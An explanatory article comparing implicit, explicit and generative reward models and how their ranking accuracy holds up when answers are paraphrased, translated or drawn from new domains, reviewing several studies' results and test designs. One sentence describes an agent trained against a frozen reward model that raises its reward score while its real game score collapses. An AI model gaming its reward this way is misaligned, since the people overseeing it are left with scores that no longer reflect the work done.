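# Reward models built from language model likelihoods, and how they hold up when wording changes

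## Three ways to score an answer, and what a change of wording is

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a number, which is meant to be higher for better answers. Developers normally build one from an existing language model and get the number in one of three common ways. They can compute the probability the language model assigns to the answer, attach a small scoring component to the model's internal state, or ask the model a question (such as whether the answer is correct) and use its reply.

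The choice of scoring method starts to matter when an answer is reworded. Two answers with the same content should get about the same score. If they don't, the score partly reflects phrasing, and so does the result of any training run, leaderboard or safety test that uses it. Measuring the size of this problem requires a careful definition of a change of wording, because if a rewrite also changes the content, a different score doesn't show that the reward model is sensitive to phrasing.

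### What reward models are for

The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then sample pairs of answers from it, have people pick the better answer in each pair, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they have the language model generate new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They use a reward model for this step because people couldn't rate answers as fast as a training run produces them.

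Reward models have other uses, and *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists several. A reward model can label new preference pairs as training data for methods that don't use reinforcement learning. It can also filter a dataset or choose among samples, in which case the developer draws N answers to one prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues compared their own method with this procedure, using N as high as 128, and called the procedure impractical for everyday use because it requires generating N answers to every question.

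In all of these jobs the reward model scores answers that no person has rated, often ones unlike any in its training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for the field, treats this as a basic difficulty, because machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the same distribution as their training data. Researchers call a departure from that distribution a distributional shift. In the agenda's Atari example, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Over time the reward model's score for the agent rose, while the agent's actual game score plummeted.

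A change of wording is a much milder shift than an agent exploiting loopholes, but it is common. A new version of a language model phrases things differently from the old one, and a model's phrasing drifts during training away from that of the answers people originally rated.

### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. For the text so far, the network computes a list of D numbers, the hidden representation, written $h$. D is typically a few thousand. A further component, the unembedding matrix $U$, holds one row of D numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row with $h$, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a raw score for that token. The softmax function then exponentiates the raw scores and divides each by their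 total, which makes them probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(\langle U_v, h \rangle)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(\langle U_{v'}, h \rangle)}$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the language model, $v$ for a token, and the angle brackets for the multiply-and-add operation. An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and all the tokens before it:

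$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

These products get small quickly. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Log probability alone would be a poor score. Longer answers would nearly always score lower than shorter ones, and "myocardial infarction" would score lower than "heart attack" in most contexts simply because fewer people write it. A standard remedy is to divide the answer's probability by the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the same answer. The reference model is normally the language model as it was before preference training, so length and rare words affect its probabilities in much the same way. The ratio therefore measures how training changed the answer's probability.

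### Learning from pairs

The training data for a reward model consists of preferences: a prompt, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. To get from such comparisons to numbers, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $r$, and that people prefer one answer to another with a probability that depends on the difference:

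$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal quality gives one half, and a large lead gives a probability near one. Training then consists of adjusting the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the training pairs of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

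This loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves it unchanged, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

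Nothing so far settles how $r$ comes out of a language model. An explicit reward model adds a linear scoring head, which is a single list $u$ of D numbers. The network processes the prompt and the whole answer, and the head turns the resulting hidden representation into one number:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

With three dimensions instead of a few thousand, a representation of (2, −1, 0.5) and a head of (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) would give a reward of 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. This calculation doesn't use the unembedding matrix, and an explicit reward model no longer has to produce text.

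An implicit reward model has no added part. Its score is a constant $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability and its probability under the reference model:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Razin and colleagues stress that developers can train both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. Only the formula for the score differs.

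### Where the implicit formula comes from

The log ratio may look like an arbitrary choice. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective that RLHF already used. In that objective the developer wants a language model $\pi$ whose answers score highly on some reward $r$ without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

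The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Writing out the divergence as an average puts everything under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

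$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution over answers. It is positive everywhere, but it need not sum to one. Its sum is the normalising term, or partition function,

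$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and dividing by this sum gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The quantity to minimise equals the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\ln Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the developer only needs to minimise the divergence, which has a minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best language model for a reward $r$ is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward, then rescaled.

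Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is a nuisance, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10 to the power of 50 answers of just ten tokens, so nobody is going to compute it. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the two answers in a preference pair share their prompt. In the difference it drops out:

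$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss needs nothing except this difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the log ratios straight into the loss and trained the language model on it. This is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

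The derivation started from a reward and found the best language model for it. DPO works in reverse. It fits a language model whose probability ratios account for people's choices, and that model is automatically optimal for the reward its ratios define. The developer gets a single model that serves as both chat model and reward model. DPO also needs less memory. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), classic RLHF has to keep four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

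In principle, the formula does not restrict which rewards a model can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has exactly one equivalent in the log-ratio form, as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. But this result covers all conceivable probability distributions over answers, while a real training run starts from one particular network and uses a few thousand pairs. Many reward functions would fit those pairs, and the theorem does not establish which one training arrives at or how it ranks answers outside the training set. Rafailov and colleagues left a version of this question for future work, asking how a language model trained with DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with learning from an explicit reward function.

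### One score, worked through

In this example, the answer has two tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1. The trained model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.4.

| | Trained model | Reference model | Ratio | 0.1 × ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.069 |
| Token 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.069 |

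The score is 0.1 × ln 2, about 0.069. Because the log of a product is a sum of logs, the score is a sum of one contribution per token, and here the first token contributes all of it. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers use these contributions to reward individual tokens or steps of an answer. It also points out that one common training method fits only the total for a complete answer, so the partial sums later used to score unfinished answers were never trained to match a target.

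The number 0.069 is small because $\beta$ is small. For the model to prefer one answer to another with 90 per cent confidence, the Bradley-Terry formula requires a difference in scores of about 2.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability ratio of the chosen answer must then be about 3.5 billion times that of the rejected one. Small increases can add up to this factor over an answer of 200 tokens, where raising each token's probability by 12 per cent is enough. Actual experiments tend to use even smaller constants (Razin and colleagues use 0.01), which require larger adjustments.

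Now suppose two other tokens express the same thought. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and the reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.3, so the ratio is one half and the score is −0.069. The formula allows the scores to differ because the two wordings use different entries of the next-token distributions, and only the network's own regularities relate those entries. An explicit reward model has a stronger constraint built in. If the network maps both wordings to nearly the same hidden representation, the linear head must give them nearly the same score, because the scores can differ by at most the length of $u$ times the distance between the two representations. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network does map paraphrases to nearby representations.

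### Asking for a verdict instead

A generative reward model is a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and a question about the answer, such as whether it is correct. The score is either the probability the model assigns to a particular verdict, typically the word "Yes", or something the model writes, such as a grade.

Generative and implicit reward models both use a probability from a language model as a score, but an implicit reward model uses the likelihood of the answer itself, while a generative reward model uses the likelihood of a verdict on the answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the answer is "Paris". The implicit model uses the probability of "Paris" following the question. The generative model uses the probability of "Yes" following a text that already contains both the question and "Paris". If someone rewrites the answer as "That would be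 the city of Paris", the implicit model has to multiply a new set of token probabilities, several of them for words that have nothing to do with geography. The generative model still uses the probability of one word, "Yes", which the rewrite can affect only by changing the text before it. A correct but oddly phrased answer can therefore be very improbable as a string and still get a high probability of "Yes".

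Razin and colleagues therefore classify generative reward models as explicit. In the literature, a phrase like "likelihood-based reward" can mean the likelihood of an answer or the likelihood of a verdict, and evidence about the first does not carry over to the second.

### Ranking accuracy and the kinds of shift

Researchers mostly compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, with ties counting as half. A model that gets 130 of 200 pairs right and ties on another 10 has an accuracy of 135 out of 200, or 67.5 per cent. A model that gives every answer the same score gets 50 per cent, as does random guessing. Accuracy well below 50 per cent means that the model systematically ranks answers backwards, rather than that it has learned nothing. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but it suits the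 Bradley-Terry setting because it compares answers only within a prompt.

Accuracy on pairs from the same source as the training data is an incomplete measure of a reward model, so researchers also test on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Two kinds of difference matter most here. In a token-level shift, the tokens of the answers change, for instance through paraphrase, but their meaning and correct ranking stay the same. In a domain shift, the subject or task changes between training and test, such as from chat to code.

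Razin and colleagues tested both kinds of shift. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between answers to general chat prompts. For the token-level shift, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the answers in the UltraFeedback test set in English and, separately, translate them into French and Spanish. Only the wording changes and each pair keeps its original preference label, so any drop in accuracy should come from the wording. For the domain shift, they used mathematics and code problems from RewardBench, a standard test collection for reward models, and mathematics problems from the RewardMATH dataset.

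They then repeated the experiment with RewardMATH as the training data, which changed the categories. Chat answers and code now counted as a domain shift, which is reasonable. The mathematics part of RewardBench now counted as a token-level shift, which is a loose use of the term, because its pairs are different problems with different solutions from another source, not rewrites of RewardMATH pairs. Their answers may resemble the training answers in kind and differ in surface form, but accuracy could also drop because the problems are harder or the rejected solutions contain different sorts of errors. The paraphrased and translated UltraFeedback answers fit the definition of a token-level shift much more closely.

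An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), classifies the changes between training and test data differently. In a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. In a response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution but the answers do not, for instance because another model wrote them. To test a prompt shift, Lin, Seto and colleagues applied reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with the same people labelling both. To test a response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, and had GPT-4 pick the better ones.

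A response shift only partly overlaps with a token-level shift. When a different model answers the same prompts, the phrasing, facts, mistakes, length and overall quality all change. The old labels no longer apply, so Lin and colleagues needed GPT-4 to produce new ones. If accuracy falls under a response shift, the cause may be the wording, but the new answers may also be closer in quality, which makes the pairs harder, or GPT-4's choices may be noisy. Isolating the effect of wording requires rewriting the same answers.

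The wording of prompts can change too. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on differing user preferences, includes paraphrased versions of its prompts to check whether the models stay consistent. Rephrasing a prompt is a prompt shift but not a domain shift. It is also not a token-level shift, a term used here only for changes to the answers.

### Hard cases

The definition of a token-level shift requires that both the meaning and the correct ranking stay the same, but a rewording can preserve one without the other. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark of transformed inputs for reward models, describes its transformations as "meaning- or ranking-preserving". In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used a handful of hand-written replies to train reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. One of the rejected replies was "My judgement: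 never", and the paraphrased rejections in the test were "I lean toward not really" and "I lean toward nope". These paraphrases are loose because they are milder than "never", but they still work as a test of ranking because they disagree with the statement, so an agreeing reply should still beat them.

*Translation.* Razin and colleagues count a translated answer as a token-level shift. This seems right for ordinary informative content, since a French account of photosynthesis makes the same claims as the English one. They removed prompts containing the words "translate" or "translation", because translating the answers to those could produce nonsense. This filter misses some cases, since a request for a limerick, a rhyme or a spelling correction need not contain either word, yet its answer no longer fits the request once translated. The prompts stayed in English, so the reward models had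 to score French answers to English questions. That hardly matters for the ranking, since both answers in a pair are equally odd. But a small network may be worse at French, in which case a drop in accuracy reflects both sensitivity to wording and lack of knowledge. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) treats a change of language as its own kind of shift and varies it separately in the prompt and in the answer, which helps to distinguish the effect of a mismatch between the two from difficulty with the language itself.

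Breaking a paragraph into bullet points with the same sentences keeps its meaning and nearly all its words, but it can change how the answer should rank, depending on what the user asked for. *RMGAP* is built on this dependence. Each of its items has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a prompt under which that answer is the preferred one. In an item on the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A change of style that is harmless under one prompt can therefore reverse the correct order under another. It is safer to restyle both answers of a pair in the same way, because the old label will usually still be correct. If only one answer gets the bullets, the old label may no longer be correct, because some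 people prefer bullets, and a reward model that has learned this preference is not wrong about them.

A paraphrase can drop a caveat, as when "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults, but not for people with kidney disease" becomes "Most adults can take ibuprofen safely". If people preferred this answer because of the warning, its rival may now be the better one. A good reward model would then change its ranking, but the test would count this as an error and make the model look fragile. A reward model that responds more to stock phrases than to content may keep its ranking and get credit for robustness. Machine paraphrasing is prone to this kind of omission. Razin and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to keep all key information and nuance, and also to share as few words with the original as it could. Those two instructions conflict where the original wording was precise.

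Suppose a reward model trained on one part of UltraFeedback has to rank pairs of held-out answers from another part. Most researchers would say that this involves no shift, and Lin and colleagues use such pairs as their in-distribution test. Razin and colleagues also call them in-distribution, but argue that they are closer to a token-level shift than to a domain shift, because the new answers share semantic structure with the training answers but differ in surface form. They use this to explain why, in the chat setting, their implicit reward models did worse than the explicit ones even on held-out data. The explanation is plausible, although Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of model roughly level on held-out data. But a held-out answer makes its own claims in reply to its own prompt, so it is not a rewrite of anything, and a model can misjudge it for reasons unrelated to wording. It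 seems better to keep calling these pairs in-distribution and to treat the resemblance to a token-level shift as a hypothesis about why models fail on them.

### What to check before calling a rewrite meaning-preserving

Published tests vary in how thoroughly they verify that a change of wording preserves meaning. *reWordBench* used machine learning models for some transformations, including paraphrasing, without strict guarantees that the meaning stayed the same, though it reports that small-scale manual checks looked reasonable. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, calls its 28 transformations "meaning-preserving" but notes that one of the three families, which imitates the noise of real-world text, may not preserve meaning perfectly. Noisy input is worth testing, but a failure on it does not show, without further checking, that a reward model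 reacts to wording alone.

Razin and colleagues checked their paraphrases more than most. They read 40 by hand and found 39 valid. The exception came from a prompt with a single correct answer, such as a country's name, where a rewriter told to avoid the original words has no valid alternative. They also had GPT-5 mini compare all 400 paraphrased answers with the originals, and it flagged 9 as doubtful. These results are only partly reassuring, because one failure in 40 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 13 per cent. If the 9 doubtful answers fall in 9 different pairs, they affect 4.5 per cent of the 200 pairs, enough to move a measured accuracy by a few points. They matter less when comparing two kinds of reward model, because both are tested on the same bad pairs. If anything, a label made wrong by paraphrasing penalises the model that follows meaning more closely.

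The automatic check also didn't cover everything the test needs. GPT-5 mini had to decide whether two texts "have similar meaning even if they use different words", and the ibuprofen sentence without its warning might well pass. The check looked at one answer at a time, but the label applies to the pair of answers.

A stricter procedure would go through these points:

1. Every claim in the original appears in the rewrite with the same strength, including conditions, exceptions, numbers and names, and the rewrite adds none of its own.
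2. The rewrite still meets whatever the prompt demands of the form: language, length, layout, tone, rhyme, or one exact string.
3. Both answers in the pair have gone through the same transformation, so that neither has gained a feature that people might reasonably like or dislike.
4. People who have not seen the original pair or its label still choose the same answer as better.

The fourth check tests the ranking directly and catches many failures of the other three. People sometimes disagree with each other about the original pairs too, so the check should measure whether they disagree more often after the rewrite. This takes a modest amount of reading for a test set of 200 pairs, the size that Razin and colleagues used.

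## How much accuracy is lost when wording changes

In an early comparison of implicit and explicit reward models, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on one preference dataset and tested them on others, so the prompts, the sources of the answers and the annotators could all change along with the wording. Their results are a reference point for judging the size of the accuracy losses in later experiments that rewrite only the answers.

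The team started from three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and used three training sets: HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, in which people chose between answers, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 did. Each reward model then ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five other datasets. This table averages the published accuracies, in per cent, over the three training sets:

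| Starting model | Held-out pairs, explicit | Held-out pairs, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| All three | 76.6 | 76.7 | 66.3 | 63.5 |

The explicit model beat the implicit one in 52 per cent of experiments on held-out pairs, which is about chance, but in over 90 per cent on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit models were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average, and by 7 at most, across five shifted settings.

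The difference between explicit and implicit models is consistent, but it is much smaller than the accuracy both lost when the dataset changed. Accuracy fell by about 10 points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit ones, so switching to a scoring head would have recovered roughly a fifth of the implicit models' loss.

Although the implicit model trails on average, for Gemma-2B it leads in 4 of the 15 published combinations of a training set with a different test set. On Nectar, a collection of chat answers ranked by GPT-4, it trails by 5 points when the training set is HH-RLHF but leads by 1 when it is Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues note that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, and suggest that the implicit model loses the most accuracy when prompts and answers both change a lot.

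Ordinary tuning can also change accuracy by a similar amount. Varying the learning rate, the constant $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data for Gemma-7B gave the implicit model held-out accuracies from 78.1 to 80.5 per cent. The team picked the best settings on UltraFeedback and reused them for the other training sets, where other settings might have done better. I don't expect this to overturn a result that holds in over 90 per cent of experiments, but it makes the exact figure of 3 points less meaningful.

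The implicit model also did worse in Lin and colleagues' two narrower tests with Gemma-2B, one of a response shift and one of a prompt shift.

### DPO models on public benchmarks

A few months earlier, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) had reported a much larger difference. It tested more than 80 public reward models, including chat models trained with DPO. Many of the DPO models did well on the benchmark's own sections. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, for example, got 97.5 per cent on ordinary chat and 83.9 per cent on safety.

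The same model scored only 52.8 per cent, barely above chance, on test sets from older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts. Among the top 20 open models, the four with "DPO" in their names scored between 49.5 and 55.7 per cent on these sets, while those released as dedicated reward models scored between 71.4 and 75.3. Lambert and colleagues concluded that DPO models fail to generalise to these test sets and vary more in performance.

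A 20-point gap is hard to reconcile with the 3-point gap that Lin and colleagues report. The most likely reason is that the leaderboard compares finished products with different starting models, sizes and training data. Developers of dedicated reward models may well train them on data resembling the older test sets, which people using DPO to improve a chatbot have less reason to do. Lin and colleagues similarly object that existing benchmarks can't measure robustness to distribution shift because they don't control the training data.

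*RM-Bench* (2024), by contrast, found that DPO models did better than their counterparts with scoring heads. It tested nearly 40 reward models on whether they detect subtle differences in content and resist stylistic bias. The ranking of the two kinds therefore depends on the benchmark, and isolating the effect of the scoring formula requires training both kinds on the same pairs.

### Agree or disagree

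A small experiment by Razin and colleagues, using hand-written replies, produced the most extreme result in this literature. They used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, all from Persona, a dataset of prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a claim. The reward models learned to prefer four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", to four disagreeing ones, such as "Considering the statement, I say no". The team started from four small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained each three times.

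Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked every pair of the original answers correctly, including on prompts they had not trained on. The team then replaced the answers with new ones that meant the same thing. Agreement became "My response would be certainly" or "My response would be absolutely", and disagreement became "I lean toward not really" or "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2 per cent right.

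An accuracy of 2 per cent is much stranger than one of 50 per cent, because it means these models scored disagreement above agreement almost every time, even though training had rewarded agreement. Results were similar with other learning rates and values of $\beta$.

The particular words probably matter here, though. Two of the four disagreeing answers in the training data open with "My" ("My judgement: no" and "My judgement: never"), and none of the agreeing answers do. Training an implicit model on these pairs makes "My" a less likely first word. This lowers the scores of both new agreeing answers, which open with "My", while the new disagreeing answers open with "I", which no training answer does.

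If the test had instead used "My response would be nope" for disagreement and "I lean toward absolutely" for agreement, the same penalty would have helped the implicit models, and they might have looked excellent. Either way, their scores would have depended on an opening word that has nothing to do with agreeing, so the experiment supports the claim that implicit reward models can rely on particular tokens. It is a poor guide to how often this causes errors, because it used only two new phrasings per side.

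### Chat answers, paraphrased and translated

The larger experiment uses realistic answers. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeating each run three times. They checked that both kinds fitted the training data about equally well, with an accuracy above 99 per cent. The accuracies, in per cent and averaged over the six starting models, were:

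| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit minus implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out | 75.2 | 64.6 | 10.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 10.8 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 2.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 5.0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | −22.4 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 0.1 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | −7.6 |

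Explicit reward models average 66.5 per cent accuracy across the three rewritten versions of UltraFeedback, and implicit ones average 60.2. On the mathematics and code sets, which count as a domain shift here, explicit models average 62.1 per cent and implicit ones 72.0. The paper's main conclusion is therefore that implicit reward models are less robust to token-level shifts but do as well or better under domain shifts.

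The direction of the differences is fairly stable. Each test set has 18 comparisons, one for each combination of starting model and training run. The explicit model was more accurate in all 18 on both the original and the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers, in 16 on the Spanish answers, in 13 on the French answers, and in none on code.

The published error ranges cover only variation between training runs, which is usually below one point. They leave out the sampling error from the choice of 200 test pairs, which adds a standard error of about 3.4 points to a single accuracy near 65 per cent. The comparison between the two kinds of model is more reliable than this suggests, because both are tested on the same pairs, but a 3-point gap on the French answers is still weak evidence of a difference.

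### Which baseline to count from

In the chat results, the explicit models lost more accuracy than the implicit models when the wording changed. The explicit models fell from 75.2 to 66.5 per cent, a loss of 8.7 points, and the implicit models fell from 64.6 to 60.2 per cent, a loss of 4.4 points. These results don't support the headline claim that implicit models are less robust, if "less robust" means losing more accuracy when the wording changes.

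Most of that contrast comes from the translations. In French the explicit models lost 10.7 points and the implicit ones 3.0, and in Spanish the losses were 9.0 and 3.4. Translation also tests how well a small model knows the language, and a model that started out better has more accuracy to lose when it understands the answers less well. The English paraphrases are the cleaner test, and on those the explicit models lost 6.5 points and the implicit ones 6.7. Almost all of the 10.8-point gap on paraphrased answers was therefore already present on the original answers.

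Equal losses in points are arguably not equal losses in skill, because guessing already gives 50 per cent. Paraphrasing removed about a quarter of the explicit models' 25.2-point advantage over guessing and nearly half of the implicit models' 14.6-point advantage. This way of counting favours the paper's conclusion for paraphrases but counts against it for translations, where the implicit models kept almost four fifths of their advantage and the explicit models only about three fifths.

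Razin and colleagues have a different defence, because they consider held-out answers already close to a token-level shift. If so, the loss should be measured from the training pairs, on which both kinds of model were nearly perfect. Measured that way, accuracy on the paraphrased answers fell by about 41 points for the implicit models and about 31 for the explicit ones.

This makes the numbers fit, but it attributes every failure on held-out data to wording. A small model trained on only 2,000 pairs will misjudge many held-out pairs simply because it has not learned enough about what makes an answer good.

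Lin and colleagues' results show how much the training setup matters. They also trained on UltraFeedback, but with about 100,000 samples, and found held-out gaps of 2.7 points for Gemma-2B, 2.6 for Gemma-7B and none for Mistral-7B. Razin and colleagues found an average gap of 10.6 points on held-out answers from the same dataset. The two studies also differ in starting models, $\beta$ and training length. Razin and colleagues trained for five epochs on their small dataset, while Lin and colleagues trained on their much larger one for one epoch with the explicit models and two with the implicit ones.

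I suspect the amount of data explains most of the difference. With 2,000 training pairs, many of the words in a held-out answer have rarely or never appeared in training, while with 100,000 few are new. That would fit the idea that implicit models depend on having seen the tokens, but also the idea that they just need more data. Training both kinds of model on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 pairs, and testing each on the same paraphrases, would help distinguish these explanations.

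In the chat setting, a developer with a few thousand preference pairs will rank more reworded answers correctly with a scoring head than with an implicit model, but the experiment doesn't establish that rewording itself causes a larger drop in accuracy for implicit models.

### Training on mathematics

In the second half of the study, Razin and colleagues trained the same six starting models on 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems from RewardMATH. On held-out RewardMATH pairs, the explicit models got 97.1 per cent and the implicit ones 97.2 per cent. Because these baselines are nearly equal, the choice of starting point for measuring lost accuracy no longer affects the comparison.

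They then tested both kinds of reward model on the mathematics part of RewardBench, which they class as a token-level shift in this setting. The explicit models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit models 51.5 per cent, and the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons. If this shift is purely a change of wording, the result shows a severe weakness in implicit reward models.

In the pairs that Lambert and colleagues built, the preferred answer is a reference solution written by a human, and the rejected one is a faulty solution from a language model. The two answers therefore differ in authorship as well as correctness. A reward model could score very well by picking up on length, layout or some other mark of authorship, without checking any steps in the solutions.

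The explicit models' result is suspicious because they did slightly better on the unfamiliar collection than on held-out pairs from their own. This suggests that the RewardBench pairs are easy to judge once a model has learned the right cue. That cue could be correctness, but it could also be a feature of style that happens to mark the better answer in both collections. In that case, the 98.8 per cent accuracy would be a sign that the models depend on surface form.

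After training on chat, the order on this test set was reversed, with the implicit models scoring 73.7 per cent and the explicit ones 51.3. So training on mathematics left the implicit models 22 points worse at recognising correct solutions in RewardBench than training on general chat did. They evidently learned something specific to RewardMATH that didn't carry over, plausibly specific phrasings.

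The explicit models may have done poorly after chat training because they had not learned to recognise mathematical errors, or because they had learned to favour the thorough, tidy style that wins in chat, which would lead them to score the wrong, machine-written solution higher. Their accuracy also varied by 4.1 points between training runs, far more than any other figure in the chat experiment.

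A cleaner test would be to reword the held-out RewardMATH solutions, both right and wrong, while keeping their steps, numbers and mistakes the same. If the implicit models' accuracy then dropped from 97 per cent to near 50 while the explicit models' accuracy held steady, that would be strong evidence that the implicit models are more sensitive to wording.

Under domain shift, the models trained on mathematics averaged close to chance, with 50.5 per cent for the explicit models and 51.7 for the implicit ones. These averages combine four versions of UltraFeedback with one code set, so they hide a large difference between chat and code. On the chat answers, both kinds of model scored slightly below 50 per cent, with the explicit models about 2 points ahead. On code, the implicit models scored 74.0 per cent and the explicit ones 60.4. Code is the only domain in which the implicit models had a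 clear lead whichever dataset they had trained on.

### Conflicting results on mathematics and code

Lin and colleagues found that the accuracy of implicit models relative to explicit ones falls almost whenever the data change, while Razin and colleagues found that it can rise on mathematics and code. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin's main test sets contain chat, summaries and answers to general questions, which are closer to Razin's chat answers than to code. Both teams found that explicit models do better on this kind of text.

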